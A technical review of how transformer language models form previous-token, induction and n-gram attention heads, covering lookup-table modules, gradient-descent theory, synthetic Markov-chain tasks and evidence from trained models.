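Some recent models use lookup tables. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a module from DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position, fixed formulas turn the last two tokens and the last three tokens into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors, and the model fetches those rows without using attention. Different phrases can share a row, so Engram uses several formulas for each phrase length.

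A gate then decides how much of the fetched vector to add to the residual stream. If $\hat h$ is the normalised stream and $\hat k$ a normalised key computed from the fetched vector, both of dimension $d$, the gate is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat h \cdot \hat k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A phrase that doesn't fit the context gets a gate near zero, which is another way to reject a false join. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great". They chose the gates that showed this pattern most clearly, so the examples don't establish how regularly it occurs.

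Cheng and colleagues report that Engram reduces the work done by early layers. They compared two 27-billion-parameter models, one with Engram and one without, using the same training data and the same computation per token. At the ends of names, layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled layer 12 of the other model. The Engram model's intermediate predictions also approached their final form in earlier layers.

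In a smaller 12-layer model, a single table worked best just before the second layer, where it reduced validation loss from 1.808 to 1.770, though it also added parameters. Placing it before the first layer was less effective, which the team attributes to the gate having no context yet. Llama 2, an ordinary RoPE model, does much of its joining of word pieces in its second layer, which is roughly where the table worked best.

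Some models already use similar tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram in blocks 2 and 15, and *NGM* (2026) describes a comparable gated table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

These results don't show that the previous-token or joining heads disappear, because Cheng and colleagues compared whole layers and did not count or remove such heads. Another of their experiments suggests that the network can still join word pieces without the table. When they switched off Engram after training, the model kept only 29% of its score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but 81–93% on reading comprehension tests. A model that could no longer read split words would probably have done much worse on those tests. Engram seems to have taken over storing many of the facts about names and phrases, while the rest of the network probably still does at least some of the joining.

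## Training theory: how gradient descent finds positional attention

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, and a copy of the previous token is of little use until a later layer can read it, so it is not obvious why training produces previous-token heads. Gradient descent trains a model by computing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), then moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A previous-token head can form this way only if some gradient points towards it while the later layers still do very little. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer has such a gradient, and that it favours attention to whichever earlier token the current one depends on.

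### A task with hidden dependencies

In their task, each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token sets the odds for the later position's token. The pattern of parents, called the causal graph, is the same in every sequence, but the odds change from one sequence to the next. The last token is random, and the model has to predict what would follow it under the current sequence's odds. It can estimate those odds only from examples in the sequence, so it has to identify each position's parent.

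The model has two attention layers with one head each, and makes its prediction in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each position $i$ takes an average of the tokens up to and including its own. The weights $a_{ij}$ come from scores $s_{ij}$ that depend only on the two positions.
2. In the second layer, the last token compares itself with these averages and attends to the positions that match best.
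3. The model averages the tokens at those positions and uses the result as its prediction.

If the first layer attends exactly to parents, the second step finds every position whose parent token equals the last token, and the third counts which tokens occurred at those positions. Nichani and colleagues trained a fuller two-layer model, found that almost all its weights stayed small, and built this design from the blocks whose weights grew.

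At the start, the first layer attends evenly to all tokens, and the second attends slightly more to matching tokens, with the strength of this bias set by $\beta_0$. Training then updates only the first layer, then only the second.

### Why the parent's score grows fastest

Suppose the score $s_{ij}$ rises slightly. Position $i$ now carries a little more of the token at $j$, so the last token attends more to $i$ whenever it equals the token at $j$. That improves the prediction if the token at $i$ is one that tends to follow the token at $j$. Averaged over all sequences, the benefit is

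$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y)}\, P(t_j = x,\; t_i = y)\right] - 1$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ when the parent is $x$, and $\mu(y)$ is how often $y$ occurs overall. Apart from an error that shrinks as sequences get longer, gradient descent changes the score in proportion to

$$\beta_0\, a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_l a_{il}\, g_{il}\Big)$$

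so a score rises if its benefit is above the average for that row, and falls otherwise.

When $j$ is the parent, $g_{ij}$ equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, averaged over the possible odds. For two random quantities $X$ and $Y$, this is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} \frac{P(x,y)^2}{P(x)\,P(y)} - 1$$

It is zero if they are independent and grows as they become more dependent. Nichani and colleagues show that, for any other earlier position, $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of two such quantities, $I(t_i;t_{\text{parent}})$ and $I(t_i;t_j)$.

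By the data-processing inequality, information can't increase as it passes through an intermediate step. Any information another earlier token $t_j$ carries about $t_i$ has to pass through the parent, so $I(t_i;t_j)$ is smaller than $I(t_i;t_{\text{parent}})$. The parent therefore has the largest benefit, so its score grows fastest and stays highest as attention sharpens. Positions without a parent get almost no gradient and keep attending evenly.

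The theorem states that, in sequences of length $T$, each position with a parent ends up putting all of its attention on that parent, except for a share of order $1/T$. After the second stage, the loss approaches the best possible value as sequences get longer. The trained model also works on probabilities that differ from those in training, provided none is too close to zero.

### A chain of three tokens

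In a Markov chain, each token depends only on the one before it, so the parent of position $i$ is always $i-1$. The adjacency matrix of the causal graph therefore has the same diagonal stripe as the attention pattern of a previous-token head.

As a small example, take sequences of two symbols. In half of them, each symbol repeats the one before it 80% of the time. In the other half, it differs from the one before it 80% of the time. For the third token of a long sequence, the formula gives these benefits:

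| Token attended to | Repeating sequences | Switching sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.216 | −0.216 | 0 |
| Second (the parent) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Third (itself) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Attention starts at one third for each token, so the average benefit is 0.12. The second token's score rises in proportion to $\frac{1}{3}(0.36 - 0.12) = 0.08$ and the other two scores each fall in proportion to 0.04, so attention shifts towards the previous token from the first training step.

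The first token carries some information about the third, since the two agree 68% of the time in both kinds of sequence. Their mutual information is 0.13, compared with 0.36 for the second and third tokens. But attending to the first token would help in one kind of sequence and hurt by the same amount in the other.

The table also shows why the proof needs an assumption. If every sequence were of the repeating kind, the current token would have the largest benefit, 0.6. The data-processing inequality can't prevent this, because nothing is more informative about a token than the token itself. Nichani and colleagues assume that the odds average out to uniform across sequences, which brings the current token's benefit to zero. Ordinary text doesn't satisfy this assumption, since some word pairs are common everywhere.

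### Weights as memories of pairs

An earlier study treats the same kind of learning as the storage of pairs. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe a weight matrix as an associative memory:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^T$$

If the input vectors $u_i$ have length one and are nearly perpendicular, multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ returns the outputs stored with it, each scaled by its strength $\alpha_{ij}$, plus a little noise. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular. Gradient descent on a prediction task changes $W$ by adding terms of exactly this form.

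In a model with absolute position vectors $p_t$, a previous-token head can be seen as a list of pairs of neighbouring positions, $\sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^T$. A RoPE head can use one rule for all positions, but here each position has its own entry, so training can learn some entries before others. In Bietti and colleagues' experiments on 256-character sequences, the head learned the first 64 positions much faster than the rest. They think this is because a character's first occurrence, which usually comes early, is enough for the task.

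"Birth of a Transformer" uses training sequences that follow the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters are each always followed by a particular character, which is chosen anew for each sequence. Predicting that character takes an induction head, which the paper divides into three memories. The first-layer memory links neighbouring positions. The second-layer memory matches a trigger to the tag left by the first layer. The output memory turns the copied character into a prediction.

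To find the order in which these memories are learned, Bietti and colleagues froze some of them for the first 300 training steps. The other two learned nothing while the output memory was frozen. The output memory learned the right pairs by itself, with attention still spread almost evenly, because the right answer is always somewhere in the sequence. The second-layer matching was easier to learn before the previous-token links than after them, though training both together worked better still. In an idealised version with unlimited data, they prove that three gradient steps are enough, one each for the output, the matching and the previous-token links.

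### The last part to form

The proof with three gradient steps imposes the order in which the parts are learned. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) instead derive an order while all the parts train together, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Each of their sequences contains $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and the model has to give that item's label.

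Weights that start at zero can move in only 19 directions, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of these directions matter by the end of training, and together they make an induction head. The parameter $\gamma$ outputs what the second layer retrieves, $\beta$ matches the repeated item to its tag, and $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it. Muşat and colleagues prove that when only these three parameters can change, $\gamma$ always forms first, after a time proportional to $N$. $\beta$ forms second and $\alpha$ third, both after times that grow as $N^2$.

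The previous-token part can be learned last because an untrained first layer already copies a little of each item into its label. When attention is spread evenly, a label at position 10 contains a tenth of its item, the next label, at position 12, contains a twelfth of that same item, and earlier labels contain none of it. This small difference is enough for $\beta$ to start growing. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, sharper attention in the first layer immediately lowers the loss, so $\alpha$ grows soon after.

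| Part of the induction head | Bietti and colleagues | Muşat and colleagues | Nichani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the copied token | First | First | Fixed in advance |
| Matching of token to tag | Second | Second | Slight from the start, trained last |
| Attention to the previous token | Third | Third | Trained first |

In all three accounts, the previous-token head learns from layers above it that have already begun to work. The first two columns agree on the order, and the third appears reversed because it records the training schedule that Nichani and colleagues chose. The signal in their formula is proportional to $\beta_0$, so the first layer would not receive it if the second layer had no preference for matches. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments also suggest this dependence on later layers.

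One of the other 16 directions would make the first layer attend to copies of the current token, as a duplicate-token head does. It stays small, presumably because it isn't needed for the task. The theory therefore gives a reason for previous-token heads to form, but not for duplicate-token heads.

### When circuits or heads overlap

A model with more layers or heads can build the same mechanism in several ways. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2025 result to such models and to a wider class of tasks. The weights again stay within a small set of interpretable directions, including "attend to the previous position", if they start there. The proof doesn't show that weights starting elsewhere move into this set, although they did in the experiments.

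One result explains why memorised pairs can delay the induction head. If "Turing" usually follows "Alan", a model can learn that pair without looking at the context. Once it has, examples that fit the pair no longer help the induction head to form. If $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual one, the induction head's gradient shrinks to the fraction

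$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v$$

If 10% of tokens are rare and partners are unusual 20% of the time, it gets 28% of the gradient it would otherwise have. Repetition increases the gradient, making it about $b$ times as large if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context.

The study also trained models with three layers of one head each, in which any two layers can form the induction head. The starting weights determined which pair did, with sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. This may be why previous-token heads in Pythia form in different layers from one run to the next. The rule isn't simple, because the circuit in the first two layers formed only when a weight belonging to another possible circuit started out large.

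Heads in the same layer may all learn the same pattern before they specialize. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer models with three heads on sequences in which the next token depends on the previous twelve, which fall into three groups of four. The nearest group matters most. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

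For a simplified version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues prove that heads with nearly equal starting weights first shift their attention together towards the most important position. One head can then shift to the second most important position, while the others adjust what they copy to cancel the errors it makes during the shift. Heads with exactly equal starting weights never separate. The later stages don't occur if there are too few training sequences.

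If language models behave similarly, several heads should attend to the previous token early in training, since it is usually the most informative, and some should later shift their attention elsewhere. Heads that had not fully shifted would look like the many partial previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. No one appears to have tested this by following individual heads through training.

### Position or content

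Previous-token heads select tokens by position, while duplicate-token heads select them by content. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) calculate when positional or content-based attention is the better solution for a single attention layer. Each input is a sentence of two random vectors, and the layer is trained to match a target whose attention depends partly on position and partly on content.

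The training loss has two main minima. At one, the learned weights align with the position vectors and not at all with the content direction the target uses, and at the other the reverse is true. The positional solution has the lower loss when the ratio of training examples to vector dimensions is below a critical value, and the content-based solution has the lower loss above it. This critical value is higher when the target depends more on position.

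This result describes how the best solution depends on the amount of data, so it does not predict that heads learn position first and content later in training. It also does not show that training finds the best solution. To reach either solution reliably, Cui and colleagues had to start gradient descent close to it. From random weights, gradient descent could reach either one or get stuck elsewhere. Trained heads often combine position and content, but this layer learns only a single direction, which leaves it little room to do so.

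*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies only the previous-token pattern. It trains a single head directly to output the previous token, so its theory can't explain why a language model would learn such a head, but it does show how much data the head needs. In one setting, a softmax head attended evenly to all tokens until there were about 300 training sequences, then switched abruptly to the previous token. Without the softmax, the change was gradual. For sequences of length $L$, the threshold grows roughly as $L \ln^2 L$ with the softmax and $L^{3/2}\sqrt{V}$ without it, where $V$ is the number of different tokens.

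Lavie and colleagues conclude that the abrupt switch comes without warning. This does not necessarily conflict with the smooth rise of previous-token scores in Pythia, because Trott measured that rise over training steps rather than across data sets of different sizes.

### What the theories simplify

All seven studies use small models and artificial data, and most merge the query and key matrices into one or hold one of them fixed. This removes a complication of real training, where both matrices have to change together.

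| Study | Data | Main simplifications | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | Sequences with one parent per token | Output fixed, first-layer scores depend only on position | Training in two separate stages |
| Bietti and colleagues | Altered Shakespeare letter pairs | Embeddings and most value weights frozen | Three separate gradient steps |
| Muşat and colleagues (2025) | Item–label pairs | Weights start at zero, three free parameters | Joint training |
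| Musat and colleagues (2026) | Lists of short token blocks | Value weights fixed | Joint training |
| Yüksel and colleagues | Sequences with ranked groups of positions | One layer, scores depend only on position | Joint training, for limited periods |
| Cui and colleagues | Two random vectors | Query and key weights identical | Low points of the loss |
| Lavie and colleagues | Random tokens with the answer supplied | One very wide layer, no causal mask | Most probable solution for a given amount of data |

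Limiting each token to one parent is the theory's least realistic assumption for language, where a word depends on many earlier words. Nichani and colleagues found in experiments with two or three parents per token that each first-layer head learned to attend to a different parent, but they don't prove this result.

### Checks in language models

The best-supported prediction is that a model memorises word pairs before it learns induction. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides the training of a small language model into stages. The model first learns common word pairs, then common longer phrases. Previous-token heads form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth.

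The last two stages seem to contradict the theory, in which the previous-token part forms last. But an induction head can't show its characteristic attention until the previous-token tags exist, even if its matching weights have been growing for some time. Testing the predicted order would require tracking the matching weights themselves. Previous-token heads in language models also help join word pieces, a role that none of these theories includes and that could make them form early.

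The Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show whether previous-token heads or induction heads form first. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also places the onset of induction heads at around step 1,000, about when previous-token heads begin to form.

The predicted effect of context length does not carry over so well. According to Muşat and colleagues, doubling the number of pairs in the context should make an induction head take about four times as long to form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the onset in models trained on web text and found that the number of training updates it takes is close to

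$$U \propto \frac{1}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of texts per update and $C$ is the context length. Doubling the context therefore *reduces* the number of updates by about 35%, although the model reads about 30% more tokens before the onset. The two settings differ in an important way. The theoretical task has one prediction per sequence and one relevant pair, while a longer stretch of text contains more predictions and more repeated phrases. The quadratic law may hold for its own task and still be a poor guide to language models.

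The same experiments partly support the prediction about repetition. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of text chunks with repeated word pairs, induction heads developed faster after the onset and ended up stronger, but the time of onset didn't clearly change. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads didn't form.

Most of the theories also describe a single previous-token head, while real circuits often have more. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists two, heads 0.1 and 0.4, in the induction circuit of a small language model. Even in artificial models trained on a harder, two-step version of induction, Musat and colleagues found extra weights that the mechanism doesn't strictly need, which slightly reduce attention to irrelevant tokens.

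The central claim, that the first layer's gradient follows the mutual information between positions, still seems to be untested in a language model. A fairly simple test, in principle, would be to measure how much information tokens at each distance carry about one another in the training text and compare this with the early gradients of first-layer heads. A match would help explain why heads that look one token back are so much more common than heads that look two back.

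## Synthetic tasks: heads that combine several preceding tokens

Most of the theories in the previous section give each token a single parent, so one previous-token head can supply everything an induction head has to match. In language, a single preceding word often allows several continuations. An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ tokens, and an n-gram head is an induction-like head that matches several preceding tokens instead of one. Researchers have mostly studied these heads in artificial tasks, where they can set how many preceding tokens matter. If the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, the sequence has order $k$. An ordinary induction head handles order one because it uses pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams), while order two requires triples (trigrams).

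### Matching two tokens instead of one

Suppose a text reads "her cat slept my cat ate her cat", with one token per word. An ordinary induction head at the final "cat" matches two earlier copies, one followed by "slept" and the other by "ate", so it predicts both equally. A head that matches both "her" and "cat" predicts only "slept", the one word that has followed "her cat".

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, build such a head in two layers:

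1. The first layer has $k$ heads. The first attends one token back, the second two back, and so on, using position alone. Each writes the token it copies into its own slot.
2. The second layer has one head. At the end of the text, it compares the last $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position, slot by slot.
3. The same head averages the tokens at the positions that match best, and this average is the prediction.

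If $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $T$ is the last position, the second-layer score is

$$s_{Tj} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r \,\mathbf{1}[x_{T-r+1} = x_{j-r}]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two tokens are equal and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_r$ sets how much a match in slot $r$ counts. The indices differ by one so that the head lands on the token *after* the matching stretch. For the cat example, with $k=2$ and both $\beta$ values at 3, the head attends as follows:

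| Token | One back | Two back | Matches with "her cat" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slept | cat | her | 2 | 94% |
| my | slept | cat | 0 | 0.2% |
| cat | my | slept | 0 | 0.2% |
| ate | cat | my | 1 | 5% |
| her | ate | cat | 0 | 0.2% |
| cat | her | ate | 0 | 0.2% |

The last row shows why the slots have to be separate. Its position stores "her" one back, but the head is looking for "her" two back, so the position doesn't match. An ordinary induction head of the same strength would give "slept" and "ate" about 45% each.

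In the limit of large $\beta$, the head attends only to full matches, so it counts what followed earlier copies of the last $k$ tokens. If the same two words occurred ten times and "slept" followed seven of them, the predicted probability of "slept" would be 70%.

### Getting by with fewer heads

A network doesn't need one clean head per offset. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with ALiBi-style distance penalties can approximate an n-gram head, using a number of heads roughly proportional to $n$. The penalty alone can't make a single head favour the token two positions back, but several heads together can isolate that token.

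Two heads can together do the job of an offset-two head even if neither attends mainly to the token two back. Suppose neither head can attend to the current token. The first has a very steep distance penalty and attends only to the previous token. The second gives the previous token 90% of its attention, the token two back 9% and the token three back 0.9%. If the OV circuits multiply the first head's output by −10 and the second's by about 11, the previous token's contributions cancel, leaving the token two back at full strength and the token three back at a tenth of that.

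A single head can also attend to several offsets at once. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for Markov chains of any order, if the model also has feed-forward layers. The first-layer head attends to the last $k$ tokens in the proportions 3, 9, 27 and so on, with the oldest token getting the most. For $k=2$ and the phrase "her cat slept", the position of "slept" holds a vector that is one quarter "cat" and three quarters "her". The reverse order, "cat her", would give three quarters "cat", so the mixture preserves word order.

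The final position needs the same mixture for its last two tokens, "her cat". But the head attends only to earlier tokens, so it gives one quarter "her" and three quarters "ate". The feed-forward layer corrects this by identifying the oldest token, "ate", from its large share, subtracting it, and adding the current token, "cat", in the right proportion. The result is one quarter "cat" and three quarters "her", the same mixture as at "slept", so the second-layer head finds the match.

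*What One Cannot, Two Can* compares this with earlier results:

| Attention layers | Heads in each layer | Order the model can represent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Not even one, unless the model is exponentially wider |
| 2 | $k$, then 1 | $k$ |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Any |
| 2 | 2, then 1 | Any |
| 2 | 1, 1 | Any |

The last construction uses few heads but needs wide vectors. For a vocabulary of $S$ tokens, each vector has $6S+3$ numbers, which is about 300,000 for GPT-2's vocabulary. The vectors in GPT-2 small have 768. The numerical precision the construction needs also grows with $k$.

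Training can nevertheless find something similar in a small model. When the team trained a two-layer, one-head transformer on sequences of order three, the first-layer head's attention rose steadily from one token back to three tokens back, then fell to zero for earlier tokens. On an attention map, this would look like a blurred fixed-offset head. The head could still pass on all three tokens in order if the next feed-forward layer can unpack them, so a blurred pattern does not always mean that information has been lost.

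### Plateaus at shorter matches

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies how such heads form during training. Each training sequence comes from a new Markov chain with two or three symbols and random transition probabilities. As in Nichani and colleagues' task, the model has to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself.

A two-layer attention-only model learned this in steps. It began with uniform predictions, then quickly learned to predict each symbol according to how often it had appeared in the sequence so far (the unigram solution). After a long plateau, the loss dropped again, nearly to the best possible value, as a previous-token head formed in the first layer and an induction head in the second. In one-layer models, the loss never dropped this second time.

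For sequences of order two, Edelman and colleagues used models with three heads per layer, which passed through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram solutions in turn. Models with a single head per layer never got past the bigram solution. This is consistent with the one-head construction above, which relies on feed-forward layers that these models lacked.

The simpler solution seems to delay learning of the bigram solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which symbol frequencies carried no useful information, the models learned the bigram solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

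First-layer heads also temporarily attended more to tokens an *odd* number of places back, although only the previous token is useful. The two-symbol example in the previous section helps to explain this. The calculation that gave a benefit of 0.36 for the previous token gives $0.6^4 = 0.13$ for three back, $0.6^6 = 0.05$ for five back and zero at every even distance. An offset-three pattern early in training may therefore be a by-product of learning offset one.

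### Why training stalls

The plateaus have a mathematical explanation. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, trained a model on sequences in which each token depends on the previous three, and found that the plateaus matched the losses of predictors that use shorter n-grams. They proved that these predictors are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes.

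The argument starts from the gradient of the usual training loss:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\langle\, p_\theta - p,\; \nabla \log p_\theta \,\big\rangle$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $p$ is the true distribution of the next token. The first factor is the model's error, and the second describes how the prediction responds to a small change in the weights.

Suppose "slept" always follows "her cat", "ate" always follows "my cat", and both pairs are equally common. A model that uses only "cat" does best by giving each verb a probability of 50%. Its probability for "slept" is 50 percentage points too low after "her cat" and 50 points too high after "my cat". These errors cancel in the average gradient unless a small change in the weights would affect the two cases differently. If the first-layer heads already attend almost entirely to the previous token, a small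 change adds hardly any information about the token two positions back. The change therefore affects both cases almost equally, and the gradient is close to zero.

It reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights, so a real model can eventually escape. The theorem does not show that training must visit every shorter solution, or how long training stays at one. The theorem also covers matches with gaps, such as one that uses the tokens one and three positions back but not the token two back.

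### Choosing which tokens to match

A model that has a window of recent tokens still has to select which ones to match. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can make this selection in a model with two attention layers and a feed-forward part between them. The first attention layer copies tokens from a window of recent positions, with one head per offset. The feed-forward part has an adjustable coefficient for every small set of offsets. Its features match between two positions to the extent that the tokens before them agree at every offset in the set that training favours. The second attention layer then attends to matching positions and averages their tokens, as before.

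During the first stage of training, the coefficient that grows fastest belongs to the set $\mathcal{S}$ with the highest value of a modified mutual information. When all stretches of text are equally common, this is

$$\tilde I(\mathcal{S}) = \frac{I(\mathcal{S})}{d^{\,|\mathcal{S}|}}$$

where $I(\mathcal{S})$ is the chi-squared mutual information between the next token and the tokens at those offsets, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of offsets, and $d$ is the number of different tokens. The divisor reflects how rarely two stretches agree by chance. A longer match is more informative when it occurs, but it occurs less often and so contributes less to the gradient.

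With two symbols, the rule adds a second offset only if doing so more than doubles the information. For example, if the information is 0.3 for the previous token alone, it must exceed 0.6 for the pair. A trained model may therefore match fewer tokens than the data depend on. When each token has one parent, the rule selects that parent, which agrees with the gradient argument in the previous section.

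The proof trains the feed-forward part first, then the first-layer heads, then the strength of the second layer. Progress in the proof is exponentially fast in the first stage, polynomial in the second and logarithmically slow in the third, so Chen and colleagues expect the same order when everything trains together, and they report experiments that support this. The proof also assumes that each first-layer head starts out biased toward its own offset. Varre and colleagues object that this assumption, along with the separate training stages, removes the plateaus they want to explain. Chen and colleagues' result is best read as explaining which tokens the model selects, and Varre and colleagues' as explaining why training stalls along the way.

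In one experiment, the model had three first-layer heads and the data depended on the last two tokens. One head learned to copy the previous token and another the token two back, both with sharp attention. The third kept its initial mild preference for offset three, but the feed-forward part did not use its output. A survey of attention patterns could list that head as a weak offset-three head even though it does nothing.

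### N-gram heads in formal languages

Markov chains have a fixed order, so an n-gram head is the natural solution. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a task where that solution is less obvious. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from an artificial language generated by a random finite automaton. The automaton moves between up to 12 hidden states and emits one of a few symbols at each step. A model could in principle work out the states, which would give better predictions than any short n-gram.

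An eight-layer transformer with one head per layer used the n-gram approach. Its heads in layers 2 and 3 both attend to the previous token, forming the relay described at the start of the report, so each position receives the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent tokens. This head does not seem to favour tokens that came from the same hidden state.

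This evidence comes from attention maps, and Akyürek and colleagues did not remove the heads to test whether the model needs them. They compared the predictions of trained models with those of simpler methods, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap.

| Comparison for a 12-layer transformer | Distance |
|---|---|
| Learned mixture of unigram, bigram and trigram counts | 0.16 |
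| Trigram model | 0.21 |
| Standard algorithm for inferring the automaton | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

A two-layer transformer was closer to a bigram model (0.20) than to a trigram model (0.25), so deeper models seem to use longer matches. The 12-layer model was closest to the method that mixes match lengths, so strict counting of three-token sequences does not fully describe what it computes.

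### Mixing match lengths

D'Angelo and colleagues explain how an n-gram head can produce such a mixture. A long stretch of tokens may have occurred only once before, or never, and strict counting gives zero probability to any token that has not yet followed it. Older statistical language models handled this with smoothing methods, some of which used evidence from shorter matches. An attention head also uses shorter matches when its $\beta$ values are moderate.

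If $M_j$ is the set of slots in which position $j$ matches the end of the text, the weight of that position before normalisation is

$$w_j = \exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M_j} \beta_r\Big)$$

The model's probability for a token is the share of the total weight on positions that contain it. In the cat example, with both $\beta$ values at 3, a full match has a weight of $e^6 \approx 403$, a match in one slot has $e^3 \approx 20$, and no match has 1. If the text had ended in "the cat", there would be no full match. "Slept" and "ate" would each match in one slot and get about 45%, so the head would fall back to the shorter match without a separate rule.

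The formula also has an exact reading as a mixture of orders. If all the $\beta$ values are equal and $\gamma = e^\beta - 1$, a full match of two tokens has the weight

$$e^{2\beta} = (1+\gamma)^2 = 1 + 2\gamma + \gamma^2$$

The 1 counts the token as a unigram model would, each $\gamma$ adds weight for one matching slot, and $\gamma^2$ adds weight when both slots match. Over the whole "her cat" example, two-token matches get 85% of the weight, one-token matches get 13% and plain frequency gets 1%. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method, also mixes n-gram orders, but its proportions are set in advance, while the head's depend on how many matches the text contains. The head also counts a match two tokens back when the token in between differs, which the classical method does not.

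A marker at the start of the text provides a second kind of smoothing. If the second-layer head always gives the marker some weight, and the marker's vector is an even mixture of all tokens, this adds a small constant to every count. With five possible tokens and a context seen once, strict counting gives the token that followed it 100%. Adding one to each count gives it 33% and the other four 17% each. Attention to the first token is then useful as more than a default target, although D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the marker's vector by hand to make this work.

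They tested these ideas with two-layer transformers, including one with ordinary residual streams, LayerNorm and feed-forward layers, on sequences of order two with five symbols. First-layer heads learned to copy the tokens one and two back. The second layer's behaviour depended on the data and the marker:

- When each two-token context had unrelated probabilities and there was no start marker, the head spread its attention over partial matches.
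- When they added the marker, it attended only to full matches and the marker.
- When contexts that shared their latest token had similar probabilities, it used partial matches even with the marker.

In the last case, the learned weights were also larger for matching the latest token than for matching the one before it ($\beta_1 > \beta_2$). This suits the data, which was designed so that the latest token is the more informative of the two. The hand-built model, whose only trainable parameters were $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, did as well as the fully trained ones. D'Angelo and colleagues leave open which values are optimal. The experiments show that such heads can mix orders when this helps, but not when they do so in text.

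### Building the heads in

Akyürek and colleagues also added n-gram heads by hand to test whether they help on real text. Each added head attends equally to all tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the most recent one, two or three tokens. This attention pattern is fixed, and training only adjusts what the head does with the tokens it attends to.

The team replaced the second and second-to-last layers, each with a set of three such heads and feed-forward layers, and kept the parameter count the same. They then trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of text. RetNet and GLA, the other two architectures, replace ordinary attention with a running summary of the text.

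| Model | Perplexity without the heads | Perplexity with them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-style transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 |
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 |

The transformer gained most, with a 6.7% reduction, meaning it gave the correct token about 7% more probability on average. Longer matches seem to matter, because GLA improved only to 15.54 when all the added heads matched a single token.

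The transformer benefited most from the added heads, although it could learn such heads by itself. The training run was only seven billion tokens, about a fortieth of Pythia's, so an ordinary transformer may not have had time to develop good n-gram heads. The advantage could shrink with longer training or in larger models, but the study tests neither. On the formal languages, the added heads brought RetNet and GLA roughly level with an ordinary transformer, which suggests that n-gram matching was most of what they lacked there.

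### N-gram heads in models trained on text

There is much less evidence about n-gram heads that language models learn from text. In early 2024, Akyürek and colleagues wrote that the induction heads found in real models matched only one token. The best counterexample since then comes from GPT-2 small, where *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that head 5.1 specialises in long matches, while head 5.5, which is also part of the circuit for completing sentences with names, mostly matches one token.

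Two tests support this. The first measured how much each head's own output raises the score of the correct next token. As the repeated stretch got longer, this contribution rose sharply for head 5.1 but stayed about the same for head 5.5. The second used cases from a random sample of ordinary training text where the heads attended to something other than the start marker. In those cases, head 5.1 mostly attended to tokens that followed long matches.

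The induction heads that Redwood Research, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, tested in two-layer models are a less extreme case, since they use up to three tokens. Part of what they match comes from a first-layer head that spreads its attention over several tokens, which resembles the one-head construction more than a set of heads that each copy one token.

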